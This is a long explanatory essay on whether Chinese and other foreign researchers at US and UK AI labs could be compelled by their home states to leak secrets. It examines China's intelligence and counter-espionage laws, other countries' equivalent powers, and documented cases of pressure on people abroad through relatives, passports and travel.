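# Chinese and Other Foreign AI Researchers at US and UK Labs and the Risk of Compulsion by Their Home States

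## What is the worry about foreign researchers at AI labs, and who holds which view?

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of their work in the United States and the United Kingdom but recruit worldwide. Many of their researchers are foreign nationals, and a large share of them come from China. Like some other states, China requires its citizens to assist its intelligence services, under a National Intelligence Law passed in 2017. Some officials, investors and campaigners therefore fear that Beijing, or another government with similar powers, could compel an employee to hand over a lab's secrets. Compulsion here means a legal order or a threat, rather than a bribe or an appeal to patriotism, so it could affect someone who has no wish to spy. People disagree sharply about whether labs or governments should treat staff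 differently because of this risk.

A hypothetical engineer at a lab in San Francisco grew up in Hangzhou, came to the United States for a doctorate, and is now a permanent resident, but she still holds a Chinese passport. She tests models that the lab has not yet released. Her parents still live in Hangzhou, and one evening her father calls to say that two state security officers visited the flat and politely said they would like to hear more about her work.

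Several things have to happen before that visit costs the lab anything. A state body has to make a demand, which means that somebody there knows of the engineer and has some idea of what she does. The demand needs leverage behind it, since Chinese police cannot arrest anyone in California: her parents' safety or pensions, a flat in her name, a passport due for renewal, a trip home at New Year. She has to have access to something worth the trouble. And she has to comply without the lab or the FBI noticing in time, which also means that she does not report the approach herself. Written as a product of probabilities, each one conditional on those before it, the chain is:

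P(loss) = P(demand) × P(she gives way) × P(she can reach something valuable) × P(nobody notices in time)

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is one in five. The chance of a loss through this one engineer is then 1 in 625, and a manager who expected one would almost certainly be wrong. But if the cases were independent, a lab with 1,000 employees in her position would face roughly an 80 per cent chance of at least one loss. Nobody knows the true figures, and real cases would not be independent, because a state picks its targets. Even so, two people can read the same staff list and reach opposite conclusions because one is thinking about the engineer and the other about the lab.

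### How the worry reached the labs

Much of the early argument compared AI labs to the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme that Soviet spies penetrated. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and imagined a modern Rosenberg couple passing the labs' secrets to Beijing. The comparison fits the fear of compulsion rather badly, because Julius Rosenberg spied out of communist conviction. He was also an American, born in New York, so a rule against foreign staff would not have stopped him.

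By that June, Google and OpenAI had already begun screening staff and applicants more closely, and the venture firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it funds to do the same, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*.

In April 2026, US senators sent identical letters to the heads of nine companies, which Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. In the text, which Senator Banks's office (2026) published, the senators ask questions about vetting and monitoring that would apply to any employee. They also ask how many nationals of the People's Republic of China (PRC) the company employs, and how many of those have direct or indirect privileged access to model weights.

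The pressure grew in the autumn. In October, tech advocacy groups told Fox News that foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google were a national security threat, and blamed a lack of federal oversight (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*). A Saudi national was also arrested inside a lab that month, as the Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by late November OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the US intelligence services to help them resist state espionage.

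Compulsion of staff is only part of what these people fear. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the US House intelligence committee, Feith named three threats to the labs: hacking, compromised insiders, and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a lab's model. An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access, and many who steal do so for money or to start a business. The engineer targeted from Hangzhou belongs to a smaller group, people who would have stayed honest if their government had left them alone.

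### What the engineer could reach

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model on other machines without paying for training, which is the expensive part, and can try to remove the lab's safeguards. But weights are large files, and few employees have any reason to move them.

Training methods are harder to guard. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) listed "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training" with weights and chips among the things China may want to steal. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as which settings ruin a large training run or which promising ideas don't work. An engineer can carry it out of the building in her head. It may also stay useful longer than a copied model, which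 starts to become outdated when the lab trains a successor, because someone who knows the method can build the successor too. In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treated such "algorithmic secrets" as a target for foreign espionage in their own right and complained that labs measured their security against that of ordinary start-ups.

A competitor that sees a lab's research plans can learn where the lab expects progress and which lines of research it has dropped. This is most useful to a rival that lacks the resources to try everything. Feith regards computing power as China's main chokepoint in AI, and a developer short of chips has more to gain from knowing in advance which experiments to run.

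The engineer has access to unreleased models, and under pressure she might not need to steal one, because she could put someone else's questions to it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export controls and lab staff, points out that a lab's internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. An employee could get answers from these models that count as controlled technology. Tests of what a model knows about biological weapons or hacking carry the same risk, because whoever runs the test sees the output.

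Lohn sees two purposes in such theft beyond any immediate use in cyber operations: to build up China's own industry and to undercut American markets and influence. How much an insider adds depends on what China can get by other routes. Feith cites a White House statement of April 2026 that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Distillation can reproduce some of what a released model does, but it gives little help with models the public cannot query or with the reasons behind a lab's choices, both of which an employee knows about.

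### Citizenship, residence and ethnicity

People in this debate often use "Chinese researchers" to mean different groups. Citizenship is the legal tie that makes a person subject to a state's laws requiring citizens to assist its intelligence services. Residence is permission to live in a country. Ethnicity is descent, which by itself creates no duty to Beijing and gives Beijing no leverage over anyone. Common counts of foreign AI talent add to the confusion because they tend to sort researchers by where they were born or studied.

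The engineer is a PRC national, the group the senators asked about, but she is not a "foreign person" under US export-control law, because that term leaves out permanent residents and protected refugees. The difference had practical effect in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have access to two Anthropic models. The order would have covered a Chinese colleague on a work visa but not her, though both hold the same passport and perhaps have the same worries about their parents. Permanent residents were also left out of a count in a letter about the US government's own national laboratories, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. The letter put the number of Chinese nationals approved for access in recent years at up to 3,200. According to the letter, there might be hundreds or thousands more who were permanent residents.

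If the engineer became an American citizen, she would normally lose her Chinese citizenship under Chinese law, and duties that Chinese law places on citizens would no longer bind her. China does not recognise dual nationality under Article 3 of its 1980 Nationality Law, and under Article 9, a Chinese national who has settled abroad and chooses to take another citizenship automatically loses Chinese nationality.

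China makes an exception for most Hong Kong residents of Chinese descent, treating them as its nationals even when they hold foreign passports, unless they formally declare a change of nationality. Officials have also contested individual cases. When a Chinese court sentenced the bookseller Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, to ten years in prison in 2020, it said he had applied to regain his Chinese nationality. Sweden continued to regard him as Swedish.

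| Person | Chinese citizen in Chinese law? | "Foreign person" in US export law? | Close family in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national on a US work visa | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Chinese national with US permanent residence | Yes | No | Likely |
| Naturalised American born in China | Normally no | No | Often |
| American born to Chinese parents settled in the US | Normally no | No | Sometimes |

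The last column matters because a state's leverage over someone does not depend on their citizenship. After the engineer becomes an American citizen, her parents still live in Hangzhou and the officers can still call. A rule based on citizenship would then clear her, although the state's most obvious means of pressure has not changed. It would also flag a Chinese citizen whose whole family had emigrated. Ethnicity is an even worse guide, because using it would put under suspicion an American whose great-grandparents left Guangdong and who knows nobody there. Profiling means treating someone as a suspect because of their ethnicity or national origin instead of their conduct, and much of the disagreement is over whether rules about Chinese nationals can avoid it.

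### Three positions

One camp would keep nationals of rival states out of the most sensitive work, or restrict them severely. In the technology industry, Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, hold this view. Senator Tom Cotton argues for exclusion in a related field in his letter on the national laboratories. He wants to end Chinese nationals' access because he thinks vetting cannot work. In his view, there are too many people for the government's counterintelligence staff to screen, and the screeners cannot reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party, which has 98 million members and could order any of them to steal. By this reasoning, an employer should not give even employees of good character access to sensitive work, because it cannot see the pressure a foreign state might apply to them. Just Security, citing reporting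 by The Information, says that administration officials suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the proposal out of an executive order in June 2026.

Asian American civil rights and scientists' groups hold that suspicion by nationality is unjust and self-defeating. Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, a civil rights organisation in Washington, and the Asian American Scholar Forum, which speaks for academics, both opposed the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme of 2018 to 2022 against economic espionage linked to China. They accept that the government should prosecute spies, but they object to starting from where a person comes from and then looking for an offence. They link this practice to an old stereotype of Asian Americans as "perpetual foreigners" whose loyalty is always in doubt. The case of Wen Ho Lee,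 a Taiwan-born American physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, still influences the debate. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement before the government dropped 58 of 59 charges in 2000, and the judge apologised to him. The groups also argue that researchers who expect such treatment will leave or never come, and that China will then gain their skills without theft.

A middle position is to grade scrutiny by what employees can access and how they behave. Just Security's article makes this case in export-control terms, and rejects both dismissing the problem and barring foreign talent. For most staff, labs would check only legal status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, as the engineer does, would also have their travel, contacts and financial ties reviewed. The heaviest vetting would fall on the few who could move raw weights or switch off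 a model's safeguards. Nationality would still matter, since the article accepts that Chinese nationals who count as foreign persons may need a licence for some work and that labs may have to keep them away from certain weapons-related tests. Some people who see Beijing as a serious threat also support judging staff by access and conduct. Feith, who opened his testimony with an imagined Chinese attack on the United States, wants labs to watch privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, in a letter to the administration about its curbs on AI models, asked how officials would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no real risk.

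## What do China's laws require of a citizen working abroad, and are they unusual?

People who want to keep Chinese nationals away from sensitive AI work usually point to the National Intelligence Law. China's legislature passed it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Some describe it in sweeping terms. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls it an announcement that the Communist Party would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. A Canadian member of parliament told a witness, in an exchange reproduced on openparliament.ca, that it obliges all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to collaborate with the state's agents on request. None of the law's 32 short articles mentions stealing, but none clearly exempts citizens working abroad.

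### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they know about it. The Chinese text, which the Henan government's *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2020) reproduces, uses *yingdang*, the normal statutory word for "shall", so Article 7 imposes a legal obligation. A 2018 amendment did not change the wording. JETRO, Japan's trade agency, updated its Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), in March 2026 and still treats the 2018 text as current.

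The article does not define "support", which could mean answering an officer's questions, lending a car or copying an employer's files. The law does not define "intelligence" either. Amnesty International's *China*, a submission on the 2017 draft, criticised the terms "national intelligence" and "national security" as vague and overbroad. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points to Article 2, which ties intelligence work to a concept of national security broad enough to cover almost any subject. The interests listed in Article 2 include sustainable economic and social development, which could easily cover an AI lab's training methods.

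Article 8 requires the intelligence agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak commercial secrets. These articles would protect the engineer only if someone independent of the agencies could apply them. Article 27 gives her a right to complain to "the relevant authorities", who must investigate promptly and tell her the result. Tanner notes that it contains no procedure for suing, or for suspending an improper demand while the complaint is investigated.

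Article 10 allows the agencies to use the means, methods and channels that their work requires, inside and outside China. It imposes no duty on citizens directly, but it means that the work they must support under Article 7 evidently includes operations abroad.

Translators disagree about the phrase *keyi yaoqiu* in Article 14. Under the article, agencies carrying out lawful intelligence work *keyi yaoqiu* organisations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation. *Keyi* means "may", and *yaoqiu* can mean anything from a firm request to a demand. Tanner writes "may demand", and Du and Yu (2020), who publish English versions of Chinese laws, write "may require". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* (Government of Canada), published by Canada's intelligence service, uses "request", which makes it sound as though a citizen could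 decline.

"Require" is probably the best of these translations. "May" means the agency can choose whether to ask, while Article 7's "shall" governs the citizen's response. The drafters could also have used a softer verb, *tiqing*, which is closer to "submit a request" and appears in Article 18, on asking customs officers to let agency goods through without inspection.

The consequences of refusing are less clear. Article 28 penalises obstruction. An agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police can issue a warning or impose up to 15 days' detention. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the person faces prosecution. Tanner objects that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help, so an officer could treat a polite refusal as an offence.

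Even on that reading, the engineer risks a far longer sentence by complying than by refusing. On paper, she faces 15 days of detention in China if she refuses, while the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 US law against stealing trade secrets, allows up to 15 years in prison when the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. If she does comply, fear of Article 28 is unlikely to be the reason.

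The secrecy rule may matter more to her employer. Article 29 sets the same 15-day maximum for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Chinese authorities decide what counts as a state secret, and they could include the officers' visit to her parents. She would then break Chinese law by telling her lab or the FBI about her father's phone call, though both would want her to report it.

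Article 12 allows agencies to form "cooperative relationships" with individuals and entrust work to them, and later articles promise such people protection, resettlement and compensation. An officer who wanted the engineer to copy research plans month after month would be seeking a relationship like this, which the statute describes in terms of agreement rather than compulsion. The drafters may have expected agencies to recruit their agents and to compel only the bystanders whose help they needed, but the text does not make this clear.

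### The Counter-Espionage Law

A second statute, which China passed in 2014 and substantially revised in 2023, concerns catching foreign spies. According to the official translation, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), citizens must protect the security, honour and interests of the state (Article 7), support and assist counter-espionage work and keep its secrets (Article 8), and promptly report any espionage they discover (Article 16). Under Article 32, which has the strictest wording, the people concerned "may not refuse" to provide information or evidence when state security officers investigate espionage, and must do so truthfully.

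That duty applies only in an espionage investigation, and Article 11 lets officers use what they learn only for counter-espionage. An officer who just wanted to know how an American lab trains its models could not honestly invoke Article 32, but he might find a pretext. The law's definition of espionage includes the theft or illegal supply of state secrets and of any other data "related to national security or interests". Article 70 extends the relevant provisions to other acts that endanger national security. If the engineer had once discussed her work with a former classmate in Beijing, the officer could present his questions as an inquiry into what the classmate had told her.

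The penalties, set out in later chapters that China Daily also carries, are again modest. For acts that fall short of a crime, Article 60 allows a warning or up to ten days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 30,000 yuan (a little over $4,000). These acts include knowing of another person's espionage crime and refusing to give officers information about it, and, separately, intentionally obstructing officers.

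Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law mentions only obstruction, while another Chinese statute lists refusal and obstruction separately. If lawmakers regarded every refusal as obstruction, they would not have needed to list both. This is some reason to think that Article 28 carries no penalty for someone who merely declines to cooperate. However, the argument rests only on how the laws are drafted, and state security officers are not obliged to interpret one in light of the other.

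Article 33 could affect the engineer more than any fine. It allows the state security ministry to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for a period if he or she might, once abroad, harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests. The article does not require suspicion of a crime. By contrast, Article 68 allows someone who disputes a penalty to ask for administrative reconsideration within 60 days and then sue within 15 days of the result, so the statute does provide for court review, but after officers have acted.

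Chinese law also covers the reverse of the engineer's case. Under Article 55, a person coerced or induced by a foreign espionage organisation to work against China may escape liability by confessing to a Chinese embassy or, after returning, to state security.

### Making rules for citizens abroad, and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish two powers that people in this debate often confuse. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, which can cover its own citizens anywhere in the world. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to carry out those rules by arrest, search, seizure or summons, and it normally stops at the state's border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it.

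The United States has relied on the same distinction. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored subpoenas ordering him home to testify in a case arising from the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. The Supreme Court held in 1932 that he still owed duties to his country as a citizen, and it upheld fines totalling $60,000. American officials could not arrest him in Paris, and the courts could enforce the fines only against property he had left in the United States.

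The engineer is in the same position as Blackmer, but with China as the home country and the United States as the host. China may make rules that bind her in San Francisco, and their reach abroad does not by itself violate international law. But Chinese officers cannot lawfully detain her there, search her flat or take her laptop. Sending someone to pressure her in person would breach American sovereignty, and anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the Attorney General generally commits a crime. American courts do not enforce other countries' penal laws, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has an extradition treaty with mainland China.

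If a researcher who refused to help state security while in California later travels to Shanghai, officers there can question her and, with approval from a city-level state security chief, examine her phone and computer. They can also seek to detain her for obstruction or stop her from leaving the country. Her refusal in California could itself be a crime, because Article 7 of China's Criminal Law covers offences that citizens commit abroad. But the authorities may choose not to pursue offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. Obstructing state security work without violence carries a maximum of three years, and it is a crime only if it has serious consequences. Prosecuting her for declining to help is therefore possible in theory, but the case would be weak even under Chinese law.

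### Does the National Intelligence Law claim her?

China can pass laws that bind its citizens abroad, but that doesn't mean this statute does. Lawyers argued over this in 2018 and 2019, when several governments were deciding whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build their telephone networks.

In May 2018, Huawei submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission a legal opinion it had commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, compared the opinion's main claims with the views of other lawyers. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor in Huawei's equipment, and that agencies may not make a company act against its legitimate interests. It also wrote that staff outside China "are not subject to the territorial jurisdiction" of the National Intelligence Law.

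Critics questioned whether a Chinese law firm could have reached any other conclusion. *Lawfare by proxy*, a paper from the Czech research project Sinopsis, which studies China, identified one of the opinion's two authors as a Communist Party member who had received an award for outstanding members. It also pointed out that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment, prison and torture. Huawei also told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance called the opinion a sound analysis but added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis found that the firm had explicitly warned against treating its review as a legal opinion.

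These objections reduce the weight of Zhong Lun's conclusion, because the firm would probably have reached it whatever the law meant, but they do not show that the conclusion is wrong. Its weakness is the word "territorial". Nobody disputes that an office in California lies outside Chinese territory, but a state can also bind people by nationality, as the United States bound Blackmer, and the quoted sentence does not address that.

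Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) addresses whether the law applies to Chinese citizens abroad. The Swedish law firm's paper compares it with China's Cyber Security Law, which expressly applies within the country's territory, and finds no similar limit in the intelligence law. China's constitution defines a citizen as anyone with Chinese nationality, wherever they live. The paper concludes that Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies outside China would "technically" be subject to the intelligence law, but the companies themselves would not. On this view, a Chinese engineer at an American lab has a legal duty to Beijing that her lab does not share, and she might well break American law by fulfilling it.

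The Swedish firm qualified its conclusion. Its lawyers worked from an English translation, applied principles of international law, and said they were not interpreting the statute as a Chinese court would. They did not address what the duty requires. The statute's silence about territory is also fairly weak evidence that it applies abroad, since some legal systems, including the American one, presume that a statute applies only at home unless it says otherwise. Even so, *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for Sweden's national China centre, treats the law's application to citizens abroad as settled. Articles 7 and 10 together make that the more natural reading.

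American officials have been less explicit about people like her. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned American businesses that China's laws may compel "locally-employed PRC nationals of U.S. firms" to assist intelligence efforts, but it was describing firms' operations in China (NCSC, 2023). Tanner's article also mostly concerns companies and their Chinese partners inside the country. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, took a similarly broad view of the duty in 2018, but they were writing about Huawei. Politicians have since applied these readings to individual employees across the Pacific without giving much argument for doing so.

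The dispute is also over what the duty includes. Tanner sees a move "from defense to offense", arguing that earlier laws required people to help catch spies and this one requires them to help with spying. Gu Bin, a law scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, replied in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that national intelligence work must be defensive.

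Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the translation site China Law Translate, made a more detailed case in a 2024 essay on what the law contains and why it does not matter. He doubts that its drafters meant to require citizens to actively help gather information. Support must be "in accordance with law", so other statutes such as China's privacy law also apply, and only obstruction carries a penalty. He considers Article 11 the best clue to what "intelligence work" means. It directs agencies to collect information on conduct that endangers China's security or interests and involves foreign organisations or individuals, in order to prevent, stop or punish that conduct. An American lab's method for training a language model would not obviously be information of this kind.

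How much Daum's reading restricts the agencies depends on how Article 11 fits with Article 2. Article 11 requires the agencies to collect certain intelligence but does not bar them from collecting other kinds. Article 2 gives them the wider task of informing major national decisions and supporting economic development. A court might read Article 2 as a preamble and Article 11 as the operative rule, but no published judgment does so, and until one does, the officers would choose the reading themselves. The text supports a duty on the engineer to help in some way more firmly than a duty to steal, and Tanner's version goes somewhat beyond it.

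### Does the wording matter?

Daum himself does not find the narrow reading reassuring. He writes that nothing in the law stops the Chinese government from spying, and that a person would still find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Several of the law's harshest critics agree. Sinopsis argues that refusing had become all but impossible whatever the law said, and that foreign governments cite Article 7 mainly because it is easier than explaining how the Chinese political system works. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that the question of territory was "a red herring", since anyone who refused would face consequences, legal or otherwise.

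Chinese citizens had similar duties before the 2017 National Intelligence Law. The 1993 State Security Law required them to assist state security work, and Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law required them to give necessary support to the security, police and military authorities. The Government of Canada paper describes the 2017 law as codifying existing practice while adding some new principles. Carlsson goes further and concludes that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens, because the pressure on them rests on power and custom rather than on any law.

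If they are right, the statute is weak evidence of how likely the officers are to visit Hangzhou, because the Chinese government would probably have passed it whether it coerced researchers abroad routinely or never. In the first case it would have been tidying up its legal code. In the second, the law would have been part of the run of security legislation that began in 2014 and covered counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and foreign charities. The existence of Article 7 should therefore move an estimate of the risk only slightly, and its repeal would offer little reassurance.

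The same reasoning counts against people who dismiss the worry because the law is vague. If the wording does not determine what officers do, proof that Article 7 demands only passive help is very weak evidence of what they will ask for. Only cases can show how often, if at all, officers make such demands of people in the engineer's position.

The law may still help an officer put pressure on an employee. An officer who can cite a statute need not make an open threat, and the engineer's father may feel that his daughter has a legal duty to help, which he would not feel if a stranger asked her for a favour. The law also removes an excuse, since before 2017 an employee could perhaps have claimed not to know what the state expected of her. These effects are plausible, but they are small compared with the weight that people in Washington often give to the argument that "China's law requires it".

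### Other states' laws

Many governments can order people to help their security services and forbid them to talk about it. These powers differ in whom they apply to and who checks their use.

| Law | Who owes the duty | Purpose | Outside approval | Way to challenge an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Intelligence Law (2017) | Every organisation and citizen | "Intelligence work", undefined | None stated for Article 14 | Complaint to the authorities |
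| Australia, Assistance and Access Act (2018) | Communications and software providers with a link to Australia | Serious crime, national security | None from a judge | Courts |
| UK, Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Mainly telecommunications operators | National security, serious crime, some economic interests | A judicial commissioner | Ministerial review, then a tribunal |
| Russia, law on the Federal Security Service (1995) | Organisations; individuals by consent | The service's duties | None for general assistance | Superiors, prosecutors and courts |

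Australia's Act creates the predicament closest to the engineer's. Under it, the police and the domestic intelligence agency can order a provider to use an ability it already has, for example to unlock a device, and the Attorney-General can order it to build a new ability. Because the definition of a provider covers any "person" who develops certain kinds of software, programmers feared that an agency could serve a notice on one employee and forbid him to tell his boss. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that companies might have to treat their Australian staff as potential insider threats. People now make nearly the same argument about Chinese staff at AI labs.

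The Australian government replied that it would serve notices on companies, not their employees. James Renwick, who independently reviewed Australia's security laws, recommended in 2020 that parliament write this into the Act, so that sole traders would be the only individuals who counted as providers. The Act already had other limits that China's law lacks. A notice must be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible, and it may not require a provider to build a weakness into a whole class of technology. Providers other than telephone companies also have a defence if obeying an order in a foreign country would break that country's law. A similar clause in the National Intelligence Law would fully cover the engineer.

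An Australian engineer at the same lab has no duty under the Australian Act simply because she is Australian. The Act applies to service providers, so it may cover her employer if the lab has users in Australia. The British Act works in much the same way. It puts the duty on those who run telecommunications services or systems, though the government can serve some notices on companies abroad. China bases its duty on citizenship, which makes a lab's staff list look like a list of risks. Other countries also impose some duties based on citizenship, but the one in Blackmer's case was to give evidence in open court.

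Chinese, American and British laws differ less in the purposes they allow than Western officials sometimes suggest. Britain may intercept communications in the interests of its economic well-being if national security is also at stake. Tanner contrasts China's law, which doesn't define "intelligence", with the detailed definitions and prohibitions in the executive order that governs American intelligence work. A 2022 US order also barred the collection of foreign trade secrets to give US companies a commercial advantage. But American agencies can still collect commercial information to protect national security, and the US could treat advanced AI as a national security matter as easily as China could. An American or British agency, unlike a Chinese one, has to justify its actions to someone outside the agency under written limits.

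Yahoo has faced demands for users' data in both China and the United States. In China, it handed over information about the emails of a journalist, Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. Yang could find no public example of a company resisting such a request other than by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm told her that China "does not have such a litigation path". In the United States, Yahoo refused government orders for users' data in 2007 and argued its case before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It lost, and began to comply in May 2008 under threat of contempt fines, which the government wanted set at $250,000 a day or more. An appeal court ruled against Yahoo that August. Most of the record stayed secret until 2014.

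The American system gave Yahoo a hearing but very little else at the time. Other companies have done better. Microsoft won an appeal against a US demand for emails it stored in Dublin, although Congress then changed the law. In 2025 Apple took the British government to a tribunal over a reported order to open up encrypted backups, and the tribunal refused to keep the bare details of the case secret. Because judges sometimes rule against the government, officials have a reason to narrow their demands before making them. *TikTok* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, described China's legal and extra-legal power to compel companies as unique, which is too strong if the comparison includes Russia.

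Article 15 of Russia's law on the Federal Security Service (FSB) obliges organisations of every kind to assist the service. Article 19 allows the FSB to enlist individuals only with their consent, which is milder than anything in the Chinese statute. Few people who know the FSB would rely on that protection, because a Russian who withheld consent could not count on a court to uphold the refusal. The milder wording therefore does not show that a Russian researcher in London has less to fear from Moscow than a Chinese engineer has from Beijing.

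## How can a government put pressure on a researcher who lives abroad?

Governments have used relatives, passports, trips home, property and careers to pressure people abroad, though the published cases seldom involve company secrets.

### Relatives

The published case most like the phone call to the engineer from Hangzhou involved Zhihao Kong, a graduate student at Purdue University in Indiana. In 2020 he posted an open letter praising the students killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported the next year that state security officers then visited his parents in China, who begged him to stop. The officers wanted him to keep quiet and stay away from rallies. Other Chinese students at Purdue threatened to report him to the embassy.

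Xu Jin, a former official from Wuhan living in New Jersey, was a target of Operation Fox Hunt, China's campaign since 2014 to bring home people it accuses of corruption and other crimes. In 2017, Chinese agents flew his elderly father to the United States to tell him to return. The next year, two men left a note at his house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the scheme in 2023.

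Officers can usually try milder threats first. Amnesty International interviewed 32 Chinese and Hong Kong students in eight Western countries for a 2024 study, and some described officials threatening relatives with the loss of jobs, promotions or retirement benefits. Such threats take little effort and are hard to prove, since people miss promotions for many reasons.

Cutting ties with relatives does not reliably protect them. Simon Cheng, a former employee of the British consulate in Hong Kong, won asylum in Britain in 2020 after saying mainland authorities had tortured him. ICIJ's *Parliamentary committee labels China flagrant perpetrator of transnational repression on UK soil* (2025) reports that he formally cut ties with his family. Hong Kong police still brought in his parents and sisters for questioning in January 2024, a few weeks after offering HK$1 million for help in arresting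 him.

### Passports

In 2020, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, collected accounts from Uyghurs abroad whose passports Chinese consulates had refused to renew. Consular staff told them to go back to Xinjiang, the region where China was then holding very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. The refusals were meant to leave them no alternative.

The harm done by a refusal to renew a passport depends on the holder's immigration status in the host country. The engineer is a permanent resident, so she could stay in California with an expired passport and apply for an American re-entry permit to use as a travel document. A colleague on a work visa needs a valid passport to keep their immigration status and would risk losing it within months.

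If a researcher applied for a new passport during a visit home, officials could use the application to ask about her work. Under Article 3 of China's exit rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026, immigration officers checking an application may require documents and electronic data. They may refuse travel documents to anyone who makes a false statement. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the rules in Chinese and English.

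### Trips home

In June 2018 the American siblings Victor and Cynthia Liu flew to China with their mother to see their sick grandfather. The authorities detained their mother and barred the siblings from leaving the country for more than three years. The siblings said the authorities were trying to make their father, a former banker wanted in a $1.4 billion fraud case, return to face trial. They said he had left the family years before, and he did not go back to China. American citizenship did not protect the siblings, and it would not necessarily protect the engineer if she acquired it.

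China now restricts its AI specialists' travel to keep their knowledge at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets and partly in case Washington detained them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had been made to hand in their passports.

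China tightened its limits on travel abroad in 2026. According to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, from leaving the country in March, while the American company Meta was trying to buy the start-up. China blocked the sale in April. In May Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad. By late September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report, relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026). The family requirement was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not establish whether it applied to the families of all restricted specialists.

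The reports show that Chinese officials can identify individual AI specialists in private companies, regard what they know as a state asset, and will restrict their families to protect it. The engineer's case also involves finding the specialist and reaching the family. But the people in the reports live in China, so the reports are not evidence that Beijing coerces staff at American labs.

The September rules could apply to her more directly. Under Article 4, a citizen whose unlawful activities abroad endanger national security and interests may face an exit ban of six months to three years, starting on the day of return. A second ground is breaching export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, and bans on this ground have no fixed term. Article 6 allows officials not to tell the person about a ban where national security is involved,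 so she might first learn of it at the airport.

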